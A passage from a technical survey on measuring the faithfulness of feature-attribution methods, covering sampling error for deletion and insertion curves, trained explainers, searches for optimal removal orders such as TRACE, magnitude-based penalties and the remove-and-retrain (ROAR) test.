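The estimate is unbiased because every step is equally likely to be sampled. In the four-feature example, the correct ranking gives insertion heights of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. The earlier figure of 0.6 also counted the empty input. Drawing two of the four steps gives one of six estimates: 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 or 0.95. These average 0.75, but a single estimate can be off by as much as 0.20. Shanklin and colleagues write many other faithfulness criteria as averages over altered inputs, and random sampling could estimate those too.

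To bound the error, Møller and colleagues use an inequality that Serfling published in 1974 for sampling without replacement. If a and b are the lowest and highest points of the curve, the probability that the estimate is off by more than t is at most

2 exp( −2nt² / [(1 − (n − 1)/d) × (b − a)²] )

Their paper prints (b − a) without the square, but *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) gives Serfling's result with (b − a)². The two versions agree when the outputs span 0 to 1. Logits with a range of 10 require 100 times as many points as outputs with a range of 1, but the printed version gives only 10 times as many.

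Suppose the outputs span 0 to 1 and the tester wants an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. If we ignore the factor 1 − (n − 1)/d, the condition is 2 exp(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/0.005, or about 740. This number doesn't depend on the size of the image.

The ignored factor accounts for the share of the curve that the tester has already computed. It lowers n only to 728 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, but to 156 for a curve with 196 patches. Random sampling therefore saves over 98% of the model calls on the pixel curve, but only a fifth on the patch curve.

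The bound covers every possible curve, so most curves need fewer points. If the output falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the heights have a standard deviation of 0.29, and the usual normal approximation gives about 130 points. Møller and colleagues also give a bound that uses the variance of the heights, but it only helps when the curve is fairly flat. For the straight line, it requires about 1,330 points.

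The 740 points are needed to guarantee the accuracy of one image's score. An average over many images needs far fewer points per image, because independent errors cancel. If the curves were straight lines and the tester used one random step for each of 1,000 images, the mean score would typically be off by 0.009.

### Evenly spaced steps

If the curve only falls, evenly spaced steps give a much better guarantee. Using the trapezoid rule, the tester divides the curve into n equal intervals, runs the model at the n + 1 end points, and joins the outputs with straight lines.

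Consider one interval, of width 1/n, in which the output falls from p to q. Since the curve never rises, it stays between p and q, so the area under it is between q/n and p/n. The trapezoid rule gives the midpoint of these, (p + q)/2n, and is therefore off by at most (p − q)/2n. Adding up the intervals, the drops p − q sum to the total fall, so

error ≤ total fall / 2n

With a total fall of 1 and ten intervals, the error is at most 0.05. This takes 11 model calls, and the bound holds with certainty instead of with 95% probability.

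In the four-feature example, suppose the tester runs the model after zero, two and four removals and gets 1.0, 0.3 and 0. A falling curve through these points has an area between 0.15 and 0.65. The trapezoid rule gives 0.40, so it is off by at most 0.25. The area from all five points is 0.375, so the error is 0.025.

Evenly spaced points with the trapezoid rule have the smallest worst-case error of any deterministic method, even those that choose each point after seeing the previous outputs. Kiefer proved this in 1957, according to *Integration of bounded monotone functions* (2022). *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions* (2018) adds that choosing the points at random in advance doesn't make the error shrink faster for a curve like this. *Adaptive approximation of monotone functions* (2023) notes that the worst case does improve when a method both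 chooses points at random and adapts to earlier outputs.

Choosing points based on earlier results can still help on a particular curve. Suppose the output shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every tenth of the pixels removed. With ten equal intervals, the first accounts for 63% of both the fall in output and the possible error. One extra model call in the middle of that interval lowers the bound on the total error from 0.050 to 0.034.

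Unlike random points, evenly spaced points can give a biased estimate. A deletion curve that falls steeply and then flattens lies below the straight lines between its points, so the trapezoid rule overestimates the area. The curve just described has an area of 0.100, but 11 points give 0.108. If most images have curves like this, averaging over more images won't remove the error. This error of 0.008 is more than twice RISE's lead over LIME in the VGG16 deletion test, which was 0.0034. Two methods with similar curves would have similar errors, so comparing them may still be valid, but a score from ten steps shouldn't be compared with a published score from 224.

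One compromise is to divide the curve into equal bins and draw one random step from each, a design that *Integration of bounded monotone functions* also studies. The estimate stays unbiased, and the points can't cluster. For a straight-line curve, the typical error is 0.009 with ten steps drawn this way and 0.09 with ten unrestricted random steps.

### Curves that rise and fall

The trapezoid guarantee fails if the output can rise, because the curve between two neighboring measured points may then go above or below both of them. If the tester measures outputs of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, the trapezoid rule gives an area of 0.5. But if the output dropped to almost 0 between every pair of neighboring points, the true area would be close to 0.

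Real curves are rarely this extreme, but many rise in places. Removing evidence against the predicted class raises that class's probability, and an odd-looking fill-in can also raise it.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the curve's total movement, meaning all its rises and falls added together, is limited. *Sharp Error Bounds for the Trapezoidal Rule and Simpson's Rule* (Cruz-Uribe and Neugebauer, 2002) covers this case. Within an interval, the curve can differ from the average of its end points by at most half of its movement there, so the earlier bound still works with total movement in place of total fall. A curve that falls by 2 in total and rises by 1 has a movement of 3, and needs 30 intervals to guarantee an error within 0.05.

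The tester can't know the total movement without tracing the whole curve, and a few points may miss most of it. Møller and colleagues' bound needs only the range of the outputs, which is known in advance for probabilities. Using it takes about 700 more calls, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the curve's shape. A precaution that takes fewer calls is to trace the full curves for a handful of inputs and see how much they rise.

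### Training an explainer on six random steps

Møller and colleagues use their estimate to train an attribution method rather than to report scores. Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a second network to the classifier. This explainer takes the classifier's internal signals as input and outputs a heatmap, while the classifier stays unchanged.

For each training image, they pick a random number k, keep the k pixels that the explainer scores highest, and replace the rest with black, blur or noise. The explainer's reward is the probability that the classifier still gives to the class it originally predicted. The average of this reward over all k is the area under the insertion curve.

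Selecting the top k pixels makes gradient-based training difficult because a small change in the scores usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores before selecting, which occasionally lets in lower-ranked pixels. The classifier receives an image in which every pixel is either kept or replaced, but they compute the gradient as if pixels with scores near the k-th highest were partly kept.

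They use six steps per image. The main text describes six independent draws, while the checklist in the appendix describes one draw from each of six equal bins. Neither exactly matches the sampling scheme in their theorem. With only six steps, the theorem would allow an error of 0.55 in a single image's score, but this is acceptable for training because the errors average out over 10,000 images and ten passes through the data.

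They also varied the number of steps when explaining ResNet50. The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Steps per training image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.520 | 0.560 | 0.596 | 0.607 | 0.617 |
| Training time (seconds) | 252 | 310 | 463 | 700 | 967 |

The gains beyond four steps are uncertain. Five repeated runs with six steps scored between 0.581 and 0.602, so the differences between four, six and eight steps are no larger than the differences between runs. The reported 0.607 is also higher than the scores from all five repeats.

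Across four classifiers and 1,000 test images, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 and RISE averaged 0.422. Schulz and colleagues' method averaged 0.455 on the three classifiers where it was tested. Ra-NEM had the highest score on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. Ra-NEM takes 0.004 seconds to produce a heatmap, while RISE takes almost 13 seconds.

### Sixteen even steps in *Learn to Rank*

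In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also train an explainer on the deletion and insertion curves, but with evenly spaced steps. They divide each image into a grid whose size varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28, and average the heatmap within each region. The grid reduces computation and makes it harder for the explainer to score well by finding individual pixels that happen to confuse the classifier.

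Replacing the ranking with a soft one, in which each region holds a share of every rank, gives a usable gradient. The shares add up to one for each region and for each rank. If a region holds 0.6 of first place and 0.3 of second, the deletion test at k = 2 replaces it with a blend of 90% fill-in and 10% original image.

Schinagl and colleagues trained explainers with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The insertion score improved up to 16 steps and very little after that. Reducing the steps from 16 to 8 cut training time from about 4.5 hours to 2, with a small loss of quality. These results measure the quality of the trained explainers, not how close a score computed from 16 steps is to the full area. An estimate that is accurate enough for training can still be too rough to distinguish two methods with similar scores.

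The main test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a vision transformer and three fill-ins. The explainer scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion. The strongest competitor, TIS, which removes subsets of the transformer's image patches, did slightly worse on deletion (0.142) and better on insertion (0.638). Schinagl and colleagues can refine the explainer with a few more training steps on the test image itself. Three steps improved its scores to 0.121 and 0.649 and took 0.55 seconds per image, about half as long as TIS.

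Both explainers have an advantage in these comparisons because they are trained to maximise the scores used to judge them. For a different kind of evidence, Schinagl and colleagues retrained the classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, but its heatmap shifted towards the circle as they refined it on the retrained classifier. This suggests that optimising the curve can reveal what a model relies on, but also that an explainer can be out of date as soon as its classifier changes.

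### Patches, early stopping and fewer inputs

Computing fewer steps approximates the same curve, but grouping pixels into patches produces a different one. For example, 20 steps of a pixel ranking approximate the pixel curve, while computing every step of a 14 by 14 patch ranking gives the exact patch curve.

Stopping early also changes the quantity being estimated. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) computes the area only up to the point where 20% of the input is gone, then divides by 0.20 to get an average height. In the four-feature example, stopping halfway and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.625 instead of 0.375. The documentation for Xplique's *Deletion* test offers early stopping as an option, for much the same reason as Samek and colleagues. As with AOPC, the stopping point can change which attribution scores best.

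Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, replaced Infidelity altogether. This established measure adds random noise to an input many times and checks how well the attribution predicts each change in the output. When they ran Infidelity on images of skin lesions, they used 640 noisy copies per image, and the attribution methods' error ranges still overlapped. The computation required limited them to 3,072 of their 11,487 validation images.

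Iselborn and colleagues' alternative removes features in 20 steps in each order, which takes 40 model calls. It flips the sign of a change in the output when the attribution and the perturbation point in opposite directions, so it can fairly test gradients, which describe small changes. The median running time fell by a factor of 9.9. The two measures agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 in absolute value, so some of the saving comes from measuring something else. The fixed set of 20 steps gives the same error on every run, though Iselborn and colleagues call the new measure trustworthy because it involves no randomness.

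Using fewer inputs doesn't change the individual curves, but it makes the average score less certain. It is usually a worse way to save model calls than using fewer steps per curve. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across images and the tester can make 11,000 model calls. With 225 points per curve, the tester can cover 48 images, and the mean has a standard error of 0.043. With 11 points per curve, the tester can cover 1,000 images, and the standard error falls to 0.009. The coarser curves may add an error of about 0.01, as in the earlier example, but the total error is still much smaller.

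### Model calls per input

Common software differs in how many steps it takes by default. Interpreto, For-Sight AI's library for explaining language models, takes 100, while Xplique takes ten but can also compute every step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens in each of 20 steps and records whether the predicted class has changed. For a single text, this curve jumps between 0 and 1, so even one jump can put the estimated area off by up to 0.025.

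The table gives the number of model calls for one curve unless otherwise noted. Image rows are based on 224 by 224 pixels, except for Samek and colleagues' images, which are slightly larger. Some counts leave out the call on the unmodified input.

| Procedure | Model calls | What the calls measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 50,177 | The full pixel curve |
| Samek and colleagues, 100 regions, ten repetitions | 1,001 | The first 15.7% of the image |
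| Random steps, error below 0.05 with 95% confidence | about 730 | The full pixel curve, whatever its shape |
| Petsiuk and colleagues, 224 steps | 225 | The full pixel curve |
| 14 by 14 patches | 197 | The full patch curve |
| Interpreto's default | 100 | The text curve |
| Iselborn and colleagues, 20 steps in each order | 40 | Both removal orders, with corrected signs |
| Schinagl and colleagues, 16 steps on each curve | 32 | The training signal for an explainer |
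| 5% of tokens at a time | 20 | Changes in the predicted class |
| Ten equal intervals, as in Xplique's default | 11 | The full curve, within 0.05 if it only falls |
| DeYoung and colleagues, five cut-offs | 11 | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency |
| Møller and colleagues, six random steps | 6 | The training signal for an explainer |
| Top-k and bottom-k test | 3 | The gap between the two orders at one k |

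## Searching for the removal order with the best possible score

The procedures so far all score a removal order that an attribution method supplies. In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) instead search for the order with the best score. They call their framework TRACE, short for trajectory importance.

They object that researchers usually evaluate a version of the deletion test by running it on a few well-known attribution methods, although the test is supposed to evaluate those methods. The conclusions then depend on which methods the researchers pick. For example, when Wang and Wang removed single pixels, switching the fill-in from zero to blur changed the scores of gradients and integrated gradients a lot, but changed Grad-CAM's much less. The best possible order avoids this problem because it depends only on the model, the input and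 the settings of the test.

### Why the best order is hard to find

The test uses only the ranking of the features, so the search is over a finite number of permutations, even though infinitely many attributions are possible. Four features have 24 permutations, and an image divided into 49 patches has about 6 × 10^62.

Wang and Wang state that finding the best order is NP-hard. This means that a method that always found it in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the number of features) would give polynomial-time methods for many famous problems that have no known ones. Their proof uses one of these problems, the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. It sets the model's output at each step equal to the distance between two consecutive cities. However, the output depends only on which features remain, and two tours can visit the same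 cities in different orders, so that their next legs start from different cities. The same output would then have to equal two different distances, so the proof doesn't work as written.

Abboud and Schwartz (2026), in *Tight Algorithm and Hardness for Submodular Linear Ordering*, study how to order elements so that a function of the first k elements, summed over all k, is as small as possible. The area under a deletion curve is such a sum. In one special case, translated to feature removal, a model's output is the share of clues still intact, and each clue needs several features. Removing any of those features destroys the clue, so the best order destroys the clues as early as possible on average. *Hardness and Approximation of Submodular Minimum Linear Ordering Problems* (2021) cites a proof that a greedy method always gets within a factor of four of the best total in this case, and that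 guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

The search is harder for some models. Abboud and Schwartz prove that if each feature adds less, or takes away more, when more features are already present, no method using only a polynomial number of model calls can guarantee an area within any fixed multiple of the smallest one. These are worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about a typical photograph.

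### Greedy search and simulated annealing

Greedy search tries removing each remaining patch, keeps the removal that lowers the output most, and repeats. With 49 patches, this takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 model calls. Greedy search finds the best order if contributions add up, as in the four-feature example, but can miss it when features interact.

Suppose removing feature 1 lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.6. Removing feature 2 or 3 alone does nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0, and feature 4 has no effect. Greedy search starts with feature 1 and gets outputs of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, which average 0.44. Starting with features 2 and 3 gives 1.0, 1.0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.40. Greedy search misses this order because removing feature 2 or 3 first doesn't lower the output.

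Simulated annealing works on complete orders instead. It starts from a random order and, at each of 5,000 iterations, swaps two patches and recomputes the score. It always keeps a swap that improves the score, and keeps one that worsens it by δ with probability exp(−δ/T). The "temperature" T starts at 0.1 when the output is a probability, and shrinks by 0.1% per iteration. At the start, the search keeps about 37% of swaps that worsen the score by 0.1, which lets it escape from orders that no single swap can improve, but by the end it keeps almost none of them.

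Recomputing both curves after every swap takes nearly half a million model calls per image, most of them unnecessary. Swapping the patches in positions 10 and 20 changes only the inputs between those two removals, because the set of removed patches is the same before the first and after the second. For random swaps among 49 patches, about a third of the inputs change, so reusing the other outputs would avoid about two thirds of the calls.

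Wang and Wang also tried simple hill climbing, which never accepts a worse order. It came second to annealing, ahead of more elaborate methods. They suggest the problem may have few local optima where a search can get stuck.

### Sixteen patches and a bound on the optimum

To check how close the search gets to the true optimum, Wang and Wang divided images into only 16 patches, which can form 65,536 different inputs. For each k, they looked for the k patches whose removal lowers the output most. No removal order can give a lower output than these minima at any step.

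An order may not be able to reach the lowest output at every step, because each set it removes must contain the previous one. In the example with the interacting features, the lowest output is 0.6 after one removal (feature 1) and 0 after two (features 2 and 3). The minima average 0.32, but an order that removes feature 1 first cannot have removed only features 2 and 3 after two removals. The best order scores 0.40.

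On the 16-patch images, annealing did better than greedy search and came so close to the bound that the difference was almost invisible. The best possible score lies between annealing's score and the bound, so annealing must be nearly optimal here. This is weaker evidence that annealing is nearly optimal with 49 patches, which can form about 560 trillion inputs.

With 16 patches, Wang and Wang could have computed the exact optimum, though they treat it as infeasible. The best order for removing a set of patches always begins with the best order for removing all but the last of them. A computer can therefore find the best full order by working up from the empty set to larger sets, using the 65,536 model outputs it already has and no further model calls.

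### How far attribution methods fall short

The main comparison used ImageNet photographs divided into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The score is the gap between the areas under the least relevant first (LeRF) and most relevant first (MoRF) curves. A random order scores zero on average. Wang and Wang add up the gaps over all steps, so the table also gives the average per patch. These results are for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with removed patches set to zero.

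| Method | Summed gap | Average gap | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, annealing | 31.69 | 0.65 | 201 |
| TRACE, greedy | 27.09 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| Schulz and colleagues' method | 15.92 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

TRACE was certain to score highest because it optimises the score that the table reports, so the size of its lead is more informative than its rank. Grad-CAM gets only about half of the best score that the search found, and even the greedy search, which takes less time than RISE, scores far higher than any of the attribution methods. Part of the lead comes from the LeRF curve, because removing the right patches can raise the output well above its starting value.

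The best score also depends on the network. With the same fill-in, it ranged from 21.83 for AlexNet to 35.25 for DenseNet-161. Edin and colleagues' normalisation corrects this kind of difference for text models. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) likewise argues that a raw score doesn't show how an explanation compares with all other possible ones, and proposes a way to estimate this with less computation.

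TRACE also shows that the choice between measuring probabilities and raw scores (logits) matters. When Wang and Wang tested orders optimised for logits on probabilities, the orders scored 24.98, which is 21% below those optimised for probabilities. The loss was 24% when they tested orders optimised for probabilities on logits. They recommend choosing which output to measure before running the test.

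### Removing random patches of different sizes

With 49 patches, the choice of fill-in made little difference. TRACE scored 31.69 with zero, 32.51 with the mean and 33.84 with blur, and Grad-CAM stayed between 16.22 and 17.38. To find out why, Wang and Wang removed random parts of images, up to about 15% of the area, in squares 1 to 32 pixels wide.

When the removed squares were filled with zeros, the output fell faster for smaller squares, although the removed area was the same. Wang and Wang conclude that small squares make the image less like the training data than large ones do. Their argument is probably stronger than they make it, because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels loses less information than removing a solid block. If lost information explained the fall, the output should have fallen faster for large squares.

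With blur, the output fell more slowly than with zero, possibly because blurred squares still contain information. The difference shrank as the squares grew. Wang and Wang take this as a sign that large squares avoid both leftover information and unnatural images, since zero removes the information completely and blur keeps the image natural. The agreement supports this but doesn't prove it, because both fill-ins leave visible edges and could mislead the classifier in the same way.

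They therefore recommend removing patches instead of pixels. This also takes much less computation, since both full curves for 49 patches require 98 model calls, but the test is coarser because each patch covers 2% of the image.

### Why least relevant first came out ahead

Wang and Wang optimised removal orders for one curve and tested them on the other. Orders optimised for LeRF also did reasonably well on MoRF, but orders optimised for MoRF did very badly on LeRF, because removing the supposedly unimportant patches first also made the output fall quickly.

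Their explanation is that the MoRF test rewards any order that makes the output collapse early, which both missing evidence and strange inputs can cause. The LeRF test rewards keeping the output high, so strange inputs count against an order. Consistent with this, the heatmaps optimised for MoRF became sensible when there were only 16 patches. Wang and Wang recommend the gap between the two curves first, then LeRF alone, and advise great care with MoRF alone.

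This is good advice for images with crude fill-ins, but MoRF is the better test when one feature can replace another, as in the earlier loan example.

### Should the best-scoring order be the explanation?

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, question the need to design an attribution method and then test it, since a search can find the best-scoring explanation directly. They used beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a sentiment classifier. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random scores. Keeping 100 partial removal orders at each step took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one took 0.4 seconds and still scored 0.697.

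The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. An order might score well because it exploits the model's reactions to unnatural inputs. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They scored the explanations on measures they hadn't optimised. Beam search changed the model's decision after removing 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME, and was competitive on most of the others.
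- They added random noise to the rankings. A ranking that relied on a few freak inputs should lose its advantage quickly, but beam search got worse only slightly faster than its competitors and kept the best scores.
- They trained models on altered reviews in which only planted words predicted the label, and checked whether the explanations ranked those words at the top.

The planted-word test is the most independent of these checks, because the others, like the curves, score the model on sentences with missing words. Beam search, LIME and occlusion all found single planted words perfectly. When only one class contained a planted sentence, beam search recovered 92% of its words and LIME 84%. When both classes contained one, beam search recovered 67% and LIME 72%. SHAP did best on small replacements such as "a" or "the". The highest score on the curves therefore didn't guarantee the best recovery,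 although beam search was never far behind the leading method.

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, apply the same idea to images. Their method inserts the most helpful patches first until the output reaches 90% of its original value, then ranks the rest with a deletion test. On one vision transformer, its insertion score was 0.856, compared with 0.761 for the best competitor, but its deletion score was 0.232, worse than the best competitor's 0.196. They say the deletion score is worse because the method chooses the first patches for insertion, so even a direct search has to give up some of one score to improve the other.

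Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) provide the best evidence for the opposing worry in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They compared ordinary text classifiers with classifiers also trained on copies of each text with most of the words randomly hidden. This extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. They then searched for the best explanations of both kinds of model, using about 1,000 model calls per explanation.

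On SNLI, the best explanations kept at most half of the words, yet the ordinary model was on average 1.65 percentage points more confident with them than with the full text. For the model with the extra training, confidence fell by 14.16 points. On the ordinary model, LIME's explanations lowered confidence by 20 points, while trying random sets of words raised it by 1.54 points, almost as much as the best search. If random guessing can find an explanation that scores this well, a high score on the test can't be very hard to get.

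On the other four datasets in the main comparison, sufficiency changed much less, but the best comprehensiveness was about a third lower for the models with the extra training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 72.78 to 47.80. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to unfamiliar inputs, on which it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the difference may instead arise because a model trained on incomplete texts actually depends less on any one word.

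*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a model's behavior on reduced inputs can be only loosely connected to its behavior on ordinary ones. The paper raised comprehensiveness without changing any predictions or explanations on the original texts, by making a model treat masked texts differently from complete ones.

Hase and colleagues accept that an ordinary model's reaction to a strange input is still that model's behaviour, and that removing the words did cause the drop. They object that the model never learned how to react to such inputs, so its reaction depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. For models with the extra training, they recommend optimising the scores directly. They therefore agree with Zhou and Shah on searching for the best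 score, but disagree about which models the search suits.

TRACE's MoRF orders for small patches look like exploitation, but a search with large patches and both curves can find what a model relies on. When Wang and Wang trained a classifier on photographs in which nearly all waterbirds appeared in front of water, the best order for a test image removed the coastline last, whereas for a classifier trained on balanced backgrounds it removed the bird's wings last. A high score alone doesn't show that a search has found what the model relies on. Planting a feature that the model must use is a better check of this than another removal test.

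### The sizes of the scores

A search over orders cannot measure how much more important one feature is than another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, give the example of two attributions that score three features as 1, 2 and 3 and as 1, 1.1 and 100. Both have the same deletion curve, although only the second gives the third feature a far higher score than the others.

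Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, add a penalty for this. At each step of the insertion test, they compare the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the inserted features' share of the total attribution. They subtract the average difference from the insertion score, or add it to the deletion score.

In the four-feature example, the insertion outputs are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The running totals of the scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 match these outputs exactly, so the insertion score stays at 0.60. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 give cumulative shares of 0, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.0. These differ from the outputs by 0.18 on average, which lowers the insertion score to 0.42.

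The penalty is less convincing when features interact. If either feature 1 or feature 2 alone is enough, the output reaches 1 at the first insertion. An attribution that divides the credit equally between them gets a penalty of 0.1, while one that gives nearly all the credit to feature 1 gets almost none. The deletion version favours the equal division by the same amount, so using both versions is safer.

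In the magnitude-alignment paper's main example, a photograph of a warplane, a version of integrated gradients has an insertion score of 0.992, against 0.975 for guided backpropagation. The penalty is 0.183 for integrated gradients and 0.067 for guided backpropagation, which leaves guided backpropagation ahead by 0.908 to 0.809. The paper treats this as a success because guided backpropagation's heatmap is less noisy. But guided backpropagation's heatmaps stay similar even when much of the network has random weights, so the new score may favour them only because they look tidy. People can also optimise the new score, as Walker, Jha and Ewetz do by choosing the sizes of their attributions to fit the curves. They reach a combined score of 0.497, against 0.329 for the best competitor.

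Li and colleagues propose two other measures. Soundness is the share of the total attribution that falls on features the model uses. Completeness is the share of the model's useful information that the attributed features contain. Suppose the four-feature model has a fifth input that it ignores, and an attribution gives that input a score of either 0.01 or 0.09. The input ranks last either way, so the curve is the same, but soundness is 0.99 with the lower score and 0.92 with the higher one.

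Since nobody knows which features a real model uses, Li and colleagues estimate soundness by restoring features in batches, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If a batch barely improves the model's accuracy across the dataset, they count its attribution as misplaced. To estimate completeness, they remove every feature whose score exceeds a threshold and measure the loss of accuracy. When they altered heatmaps while hardly changing the order of the features, the deletion curves overlapped, but soundness and completeness both distinguished the altered versions.

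Restoring features in batches can still undervalue redundant ones. If feature 2 can replace feature 1, restoring it after feature 1 doesn't improve accuracy, so the procedure scores it as useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution can depend on which others are present, and they use batches to reduce this bias.

The new measures also don't show whether the third feature in their own example matters 100 times as much as the first. If the model uses all three features, both attributions have a soundness of 1. Their completeness can differ, because a threshold at half the highest score removes two features for the first attribution and one for the second.

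Zhou and Shah concede that their search only ranks the features, but say that researchers have hardly studied whether the sizes of attribution scores are useful to anyone, and that popular tools often show only the top few features. This defence is fair when users see a short list, but weaker for heatmaps, where the size of the score determines the strength of the colour.

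## Retraining the model after removal, and cheaper substitutes

Removing features can lower a model's output because evidence is missing or because the altered input is unlike the data the model was trained on. Training a model on altered inputs reduces this mismatch, so any remaining loss of accuracy is more likely to come from missing information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much difference retraining makes. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network that had classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the useful information, and the original network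 failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), starts with an attribution for every training and test image. The tester replaces the highest-scoring pixels of each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution, because it means the removed pixels held information the new network could not find elsewhere. They ran the test with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

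The ROAR study compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs (ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101). It also ran the opposite test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest. Together, the two tests produced 540 altered datasets. Five networks were trained on each, for a total of 2,700 trainings, half of them for ROAR itself. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

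| Pixels ranked by | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradients | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal, apart from a tiny lead for guided backpropagation at 10%. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work because accuracy fell quickly. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both combine heatmaps, in this case gradient heatmaps, from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Averaging the scores without squaring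 them did not produce a similar improvement.

Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but the number of trainings it requires limits its use. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five removal levels, three times each. This took 120 trainings, too many for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

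### The retrained model is a different model

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of how well an attribution finds a dataset's key features.

Suppose features 1 and 4 of the four-feature example always carry the same information, but feature 1 contributes 0.4 to the model's output and feature 4 only 0.1. Removing feature 1 lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.6, so ranking it first is correct for this model. But a model retrained without feature 1 can use feature 4 instead and perform just as well.

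Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels weren't useful to the original network or other pixels contain the same information. In the second case, accuracy should fall sharply once all the pixels containing that information are removed, which is one reason to test several removal levels.

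The first part of this reply doesn't always hold. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct an example with two pixels, where the first determines the label and the second is pure noise. An attribution that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible ROAR score, even if the model being explained uses only the second.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and tested a ranking that puts the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that ROAR correctly exposes a bad ranking. However, their formula adds the same random noise to all 16 features in different amounts, so a least-squares model uses the 12 features to cancel the noise in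 the other four. The original model therefore did depend on the 12 features, as the test without retraining showed, even though ROAR correctly showed that they carry no information about the label.

### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. The new network can learn to recognise a class from the shape of the removed area. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record which pixels were removed but contain no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

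They analyse this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known, so it corrects for any part of the mask that the fill-in hides.

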